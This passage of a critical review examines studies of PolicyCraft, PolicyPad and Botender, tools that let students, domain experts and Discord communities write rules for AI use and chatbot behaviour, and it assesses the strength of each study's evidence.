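Whenever students created or edited a rule, they reported what had prompted the change. Specific cases prompted 58% of changes in the PolicyCraft groups and 53% in the baseline groups. The gap was larger for cases that someone else had shared, which prompted 32% of changes with PolicyCraft and 19% in the baseline groups. In a survey afterwards, PolicyCraft users also gave higher ratings for how easily they could understand why people agreed or disagreed, by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale.

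For example, a rule on brainstorming project ideas initially required that ideas "ultimately come from students themselves". One student added a case about Alex, who takes an idea from an AI tool, researches it thoroughly and modifies it. The student labelled this "disallowed", but all seven people who voted wanted to allow it, and an alert appeared. Someone then rewrote the rule so that students could use an AI's idea if they improved it or researched it extensively. After more edits, the rule won majority support. The baseline group in the same class kept the original condition and added only that students must document or cite the AI's ideas.

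These findings fit Kuo and colleagues' explanation that students agreed more because they understood one another better. But the study didn't test whether this understanding caused the agreement in the final vote. Students with PolicyCraft also had many more cases from other people to respond to, so we would expect them to do so more often even if PolicyCraft didn't increase consensus.

PolicyCraft's three AI assistants, which could suggest cases, revisions or new rules, probably made little difference. The 32 students with access used them only 26 times in total. Some found them helpful for seeing both sides of a question, but others preferred cases from their own lives and found the AI's cases repetitive and less reliable. Kuo later used machine-generated cases again in Botender.

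### Were the rules any better?

Kuo and colleagues also asked students from outside the two classes to rate the rules that had won majority support. Each rater saw one set from a PolicyCraft group and one from a baseline group, without knowing which was which. They scored individual rules for quality, clarity and feasibility, and each set for comprehensiveness and coherence. The scores did not differ significantly between the two systems.

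The raters' comments were divided. One liked the PolicyCraft rules because they made it easy to look up whether a particular use was allowed, and thought the baseline rules read like "a list of sentiments about GenAI". Another found the PolicyCraft rules "a little too comprehensive" for students and instructors to keep track of.

The instructor of Class 1 thought the PolicyCraft rules were much better than the baseline ones, while the instructor of Class 2 found them more nuanced but redundant, and couldn't say which set was better overall. The Class 1 rules also have some redundancy, with one rule on using AI to understand concepts and another on using it to understand course material. Both instructors wanted students to have more help combining and generalising their rules. Neither instructor was a neutral judge, since both were co-authors and knew which rules came from PolicyCraft.

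The repetition probably comes from the method. If members keep finding cases that a rule handles badly, they will add exceptions and new rules, and nothing in PolicyCraft prompts them to merge the results. Kuo and colleagues suggest adding a stage for merging before the final vote. They also suggest publishing shorter rules together with the students' cases, much as courts in the United States use both statutes and past decisions.

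### How strong is the comparison?

The random split within each class is a strength because it makes it less likely that one group started out with more agreeable students. Both groups wrote their own rules, so the satisfaction of having a say can't fully explain why PolicyCraft users liked theirs more. But this also means that the experiment compares two ways for a community to write rules, rather than comparing a community's rules with rules imposed from above.

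The main weakness is that there were only four groups, one using each system in each class. Students in a group read and edit the same rules, so one persuasive person or a good early draft can influence all the votes. Kuo and colleagues ran a regression on the entropy of the 80 rules, controlling for class, and found that PolicyCraft lowered it by 0.19 (p = 0.02). But this treats every rule as independent evidence, although the same students voted on all the rules in their group. If we count groups instead, PolicyCraft did better in both classes, which would happen a quarter of the time if the system made no difference.

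The quota may also have made the baseline look worse. Students using PolicyCraft could meet it partly by adding cases and giving reasons, while baseline students could only write, edit or discuss rules. This may be why baseline students proposed about 1.4 rules each, compared with 0.9 for PolicyCraft users. In Class 2, the two groups had almost the same number of well-supported rules (seven and eight), but the baseline group also wrote twelve that failed, compared with three for the PolicyCraft group. Baseline students may have written some of those twelve to fill the quota.

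Turnout could also matter, because a student who doesn't vote makes it harder for a popular rule to reach the required lead. Kuo and colleagues give full vote counts for four rules from Class 1, two from each group. In the baseline group, 16 and 14 of the 22 students voted on the two rules, while 19 and 17 of the 20 PolicyCraft students voted on theirs. Four rules are too few to show a pattern, but people may well skip votes when they have 31 rules to vote on. Turnout is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because entropy doesn't count missing votes and it also favoured PolicyCraft.

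The study gives moderate evidence that working from cases helps a small group agree on rules. It doesn't show which case feature helped most, because the baseline lacked all of them. It also doesn't show whether students followed the rules afterwards.

### Who made the final decision

The instructors, rather than the students' votes, settled the course rules. After a class discussion, each instructor combined the best-supported rules into one set, shared it with the students in Google Docs for comments and then made it official. The instructors had also written the starting rules and would be grading the students.

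Software alone is not enough to put Ostrom's principle into practice. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyCraft "cannot, on its own, overcome power dynamics" between groups in a community. They write that members of Wikipedia may be able to put their rules into effect themselves. In a more hierarchical community, leaders may have to approve the rules first, and PolicyCraft can help members show them that a proposal has wide support.

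In Class 1, the PolicyCraft group voted to ban AI-generated grading and feedback, except on work graded only for completion. The instructor described the rule as creative and unexpected. Kuo and colleagues do not report whether it became part of the official course policy.

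## PolicyPad and Botender: groups deciding how a language model should behave

A group that writes rules for a language model can see within seconds how the model responds under them, while a class that adopts a rule on AI has to wait to find out whether students follow it. Two systems presented at CHI in 2026 use this quick feedback. With PolicyPad, small groups of experts write rules for how chatbots should answer questions in their field. With Botender, members of a Discord server write the instructions for their own bot. K. J. Kevin Feng led the work on PolicyPad, with Kuo as second author, and Kuo led Botender.

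### Nineteen workshops without a model

For *PolicyPad* (2026), Feng, Kuo and colleagues first observed a project at OpenAI. From January to April 2024, OpenAI and a few outside researchers held 19 online workshops with nine mental health experts, eight of whom had doctorates in clinical psychology. The experts sorted example questions from chatbot users into categories, then drafted rules for the model's answers and voted on them.

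The experts never tried the rules on a model. For example, they barred the model from playing down a user's feelings, but didn't check whether the rule worked. Playing down feelings can help in therapy, but they thought a model would struggle to judge when to do it. One expert pointed out that a rule that looked good might have unexpected consequences, and wanted to see how the rules "actually play out". The experts could have opened a chatbot during the workshops, but the researchers saw no one do so. The experts may have been too busy, or may not have known how to give a chatbot their own instructions.

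The experts also spent a lot of time on wording. They made more progress when they had a sample conversation in front of them. For a message from someone with dark thoughts, one expert wanted the model to ask how severe the thoughts were and how long they had lasted. Another suggested asking the person to rate their safety from 0 to 10, and a third wanted the model to ask whether the person could afford therapy.

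### Drafting, testing and revising

PolicyPad came out of these workshops, and the same experts commented on three early versions. Group members write the policy together in a shared online document, much like a Google Doc. Each member also has a private sidebar of scenarios, which are short conversations between a user and a chatbot. The chatbot is Meta's Llama 3.3, which receives the group's document as its prompt.

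Suppose a tenant in one scenario asks about an eviction notice, and the model answers without asking where the tenant lives. A member flags the reply, and the group adds a rule that the model must ask about location first. Anyone can then regenerate the reply to see whether the model asks, or continue the conversation as a tenant who won't answer. When the group saves the policy, PolicyPad regenerates the latest reply in every scenario, so members can check whether the new rule has made any other answers worse.

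A group can also start from the answer it wants. Members rewrite the model's reply together, and a second language model suggests a rule that would lead to the rewritten reply. In the study that followed, participants accepted every suggestion. One participant explained that even imperfect suggestions gave the group ideas.

PolicyPad also displays a short list of standards for the policy itself, such as clear wording and the use of real professional practice. Some lawyers objected to the professional practice standard, arguing that lawyers' ethical rules don't apply to AI. One added that under those rules a model couldn't even begin to suggest answers.

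### The test with 22 experts

Feng and colleagues tested PolicyPad with ten mental health experts and twelve legal experts, in eight groups of two to four. Five of the mental health experts had also taken part in the OpenAI workshops. Each group spent 25 minutes with PolicyPad and 25 with a baseline system. They wrote rules on tone with one system and firm limits on the model's behaviour with the other. The researchers varied the order and which task the groups did with which system.

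The baseline had the same shared document and the same model in a sidebar, but left out the built-in scenarios, the list of standards and the suggested rules. Both systems let experts test rules on a model, something the OpenAI workshops had lacked, so the comparison can't show how much that testing helps.

The main measure was novelty, meaning whether a statement added anything to three existing sources: OpenAI's Model Spec, the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 for its Claude models, and principles from earlier workshops with lawyers. GPT-4.1, a language model, compared each statement with these sources under three definitions of novelty. If it classified a statement as novel under all three, two members of the research team made the final decision.

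The two annotators first worked separately. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of statements on which the annotators agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Their kappa was 0.41, which means they agreed on about 70% of the statements if chance alone would produce agreement on half. They then discussed the rest and counted the two they still couldn't agree on as not novel.

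Groups wrote 40 novel statements with PolicyPad (51.9% of their statements) and 10 with the baseline (18.2%). These percentages imply totals of 77 and 55 statements, so the groups also wrote more with PolicyPad in the same time.

The gap is large, but "novel" was hard to define, and the researchers don't say whether the annotators knew which system each statement came from. Some of the 40 may also have started as suggestions from the second language model, which baseline users didn't have. The result is good evidence that the system as a whole helps groups produce more new rules, but weaker evidence that it draws out more of what experts know.

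The new policies may not be better. Experts from other groups in the same field rated policies from both systems on importance and on how much they agreed with them, and the scores did not differ significantly. The 50 novel statements vary a lot. Under one, the model should not advise heavy drinkers to stop drinking without medical help, which could prevent serious harm because sudden withdrawal can be dangerous. Under another, it should simply not talk about research studies.

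### How the experts' rules differ from the companies' rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI staff use it as a guide in training, and models also learn from it directly. Anthropic trains Claude partly on feedback from an AI system that follows the constitution. Both documents apply to almost any subject, so it isn't surprising that therapists and lawyers found things to add.

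Many of their additions concern when the model should hand over to a person. One legal group wanted it to answer "what can I do" questions but leave "what should I do" to a lawyer. Other additions set out procedures, such as explaining early that the conversation is not confidential. Several groups wanted the model to ask for key facts before it gives advice.

The novel statements are often new only in their detail. Under one of them, the model should begin with warmth and empathy, and show more empathy to people in greater distress. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had already described the default style as warm and empathetic, so the experts added the adjustment for distress.

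Feng and colleagues point out that companies keep revising these documents. The novelty figures therefore apply only to the versions used in the study. Someone would have to repeat the comparison to find out how many of the 50 statements are still new.

It is also unclear where the experts' rules should go. A document that covers almost any subject has little room for a rule as specific as asking for a tenant's location. Such rules might fit better in separate guidance for law or medicine, or the experts' scenarios could serve as tests of the model's judgment. Either way, a company would have more work to do, because PolicyPad's policies are rough prototypes and a rule that works as a prompt for Llama may work differently when the company trains it into another model.

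In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "help shape". But Feng and colleagues do not report that OpenAI adopted any rule from the workshops. The workshops would be L1 at most on Ovadya and colleagues' scale of democratic levels, because the experts could only advise and OpenAI could use or ignore their advice.

The experts are also not the people who will ask a chatbot for help, and the study did not recruit anyone as a client or patient. Therapists and lawyers have their own interests, since a chatbot could take some of their work. Feng and colleagues see this as a reason to include them, because they can write rules that stop a model from imitating them, but it is also a reason to include others. Under one novel statement, the model should encourage users to hire an attorney for certain steps. This may be sound advice, but it also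 benefits attorneys, and a tenant who can't afford one might have written a different rule.

### How Botender works

In Botender, the people who write the bot's rules also use the server where it runs. Each task has a trigger, which sets when the bot should respond, and an action, which sets what it should do. One language model reads each message and picks the task that fits best, if any, and another writes the reply. For instance, if someone advertises a paid study in the wrong channel, the bot can direct them to the right one.

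A member proposes a task on Botender's website, which opens a discussion thread on Discord. The website shows how the bot would reply to several test messages. Members mark the replies as good or bad, which saves these cases. Anyone can edit the proposal, and Botender then reruns the saved cases to show whether the edit has brought back an old problem. By default, a change needs three upvotes before members can deploy it.

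Students using PolicyCraft had made little use of its AI-written cases. Kuo and colleagues gave such cases a much larger role in Botender and used them to look for three common flaws in prompts: ambiguous phrases, phrases so narrow that the bot misses relevant messages, and instructions that may harm the community, for example by driving away newcomers. Botender searches for each flaw separately.

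Suppose a task tells the bot to post a reminder to be respectful whenever someone uses "inappropriate language". The search for ambiguity might go like this:

1. A language model reads the task and picks out "inappropriate language", because people could disagree about whether this includes mild swearing.
2. The model writes a message to test the phrase, such as "this damn code finally works", and chooses a channel for it.
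3. Botender sends the message to the bot, which replies with the reminder.
4. The model checks whether the exchange makes the problem obvious. A rebuke for a cheerful message does, so Botender keeps the case. It would discard a vicious insult that received the same rebuke, because most people would expect that.
5. The model selects five cases from all three searches, looking for those most likely to make members rethink the prompt and avoiding near-duplicates.

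After seeing this case, members might limit the trigger to insults aimed at another person. The search for wording that is too narrow could then produce an insult aimed at a group of people, which the new trigger would miss.

GPT-4.1 does all of this and also runs the bot, so it may miss problems caused by how it interprets prompts. It also receives a description of the community, which members can edit to get more relevant cases. None of the groups in the later trial changed the default description, which is of a generally friendly server whose members share an interest. Botender doesn't check for conflicts between tasks, although some participants wanted it to.

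### Do the generated cases help?

Kuo and colleagues first tested the cases in an online survey of 90 people with experience in online communities. The researchers wrote nine prompts, and ten people reviewed each one. Every reviewer saw five cases from Botender and five ordinary test cases that the same language model had written, without knowing which were which.

Botender's cases scored higher for revealing ways to improve the prompt (4.1 on average, against 3.5) and for showing where people might disagree about the bot's reply (3.9 against 3.2). Both differences were statistically significant. When reviewers had to choose the set that exposed more problems, most chose Botender's. One described the ordinary cases as "more cut and dry".

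The nine prompts made the test easier for Botender, because the researchers chose three to represent each flaw it checks for. A community's own prompts may have other problems. The reviewers also had no stake in how the bot behaved, and they only predicted disagreement.

### Five days on six Discord servers

The field trial used real communities. Small groups from six servers designed their own bots over five days:

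| Server | Participants | Members | Proposals | Deployed tasks | Saved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends | 5 | 5 | 32 | 18 | 166 |
| Fans of an indie band | 3 | 17 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Research lab | 6 | 27 | 23 | 10 | 204 |
| Gaming community | 6 | 50 | 37 | 17 | 183 |
| Friends and gamers | 5 | 66 | 28 | 16 | 165 |
| Student hackathon club | 6 | 429 | 14 | 4 | 68 |
| Total | 31 | 594 | 137 | 69 | 800 |

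The bots differed from server to server. The lab's bot told people how to get access to the building, while one group's bot answered angry messages like a cowboy calming a horse. Participants strongly agreed that their bot suited the community, with an average rating of 6.1 out of 7.

The trial's requirements make the totals less impressive. Each participant received $100 and had to create or edit at least one proposal a day, a minimum of 155 actions for the whole trial. Each group also had to deploy at least three tasks. Most groups deployed many more, but the total of 69 includes a greeting that comes with Botender. Without it, the band's fans deployed only three tasks.

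Participants had to vote on a case before saving an edit, and again before voting to deploy it. Botender generated 95% of the 800 saved cases. This shows that people found its cases convenient, but those cases appeared automatically, while participants had to type in their own.

Participants' reports about their edits are a better sign. They said they made 59% of their edits to address specific cases and 37% to address general issues. One said the cases exposed descriptions that weren't detailed enough. But the study had no comparison group, and in the PolicyCraft experiment, even students without the case features made 53% of their changes in response to specific cases. Participants also rated the cases higher for revealing improvements (6.3 out of 7) than for revealing disagreement (5.5).

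Thirty of the 31 participants wanted to keep using Botender. The exception was an administrator who wanted to remove tasks without needing anyone else's vote. The result is encouraging, but wanting to continue after a paid five-day trial is weak evidence of lasting use.

Some of the deployed tasks also required things the bot couldn't reliably do. It sees one message and the channel name, and can send one reply. The band's fans told it to welcome people posting for the first time, but it had no record of who had posted before. Participants wanted it to follow whole conversations, remember birthdays and block messages. Kuo and colleagues designed Botender so that developers could add such abilities, but note that a bot with more permissions could do more damage. PolicyPad is more realistic in that its users can continue a conversation to see how the model's answers develop.

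The close friends wrote a task called "gaslight", which told the bot to deny facts and dismiss people's feelings as irrational. Kuo and colleagues cite it as an example of cases discouraging a group from adopting a proposal, because members hesitated when they saw the bot's replies. Yet their list of deployed tasks includes it, along with another task from the same server that answers half of all posts about mental health with "It is what it is".

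The experts who used PolicyPad would probably have banned both. All five server members took part in the trial, so this may have been a joke they all understood, though someone in real distress could still have received a cruel reply. On a larger server, members who had no say in the joke could receive the same replies.

### From six people to thousands

The friends' server was the only one where every member took part. In the hackathon club, six people designed a bot for a server of 429, and three upvotes were enough to deploy a task. On the band's server, the same threshold meant that all three participants had to agree. Communities can change the threshold, but a low one lets a few people decide for everyone, and a high one may block useful changes because most members never vote.

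The Wikimedia community's Discord server has nearly 10,000 members. To make Botender work at that size, Kuo and colleagues suggest having people who know the community's norms edit proposals while others contribute cases. Members could also react to the bot's messages directly on Discord, which would take less effort than visiting a website.

Feng and colleagues would keep the groups small and hold many discussions in parallel. They take the idea from citizens' assemblies that meet locally and pass their conclusions up to a regional or national assembly. Software such as Polis could help combine the results.

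Combining the policies would be difficult. Mental health experts disagreed among themselves about whether a model should act like a therapist, and lawyers disagreed about whether it should suggest next steps. One legal statement bans expressions of empathy when a question is purely legal, while the mental health experts wanted answers to begin with empathy. It is unclear how a model following both should answer a frightened tenant who is facing eviction. Even agreement within a group may not mean much, because participants rarely challenged one another, perhaps out of politeness.

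If each group passed on its saved cases along with its rules, the organisers could run the combined policy on all the cases and see which groups' judgments it overrides. Neither study tested this.
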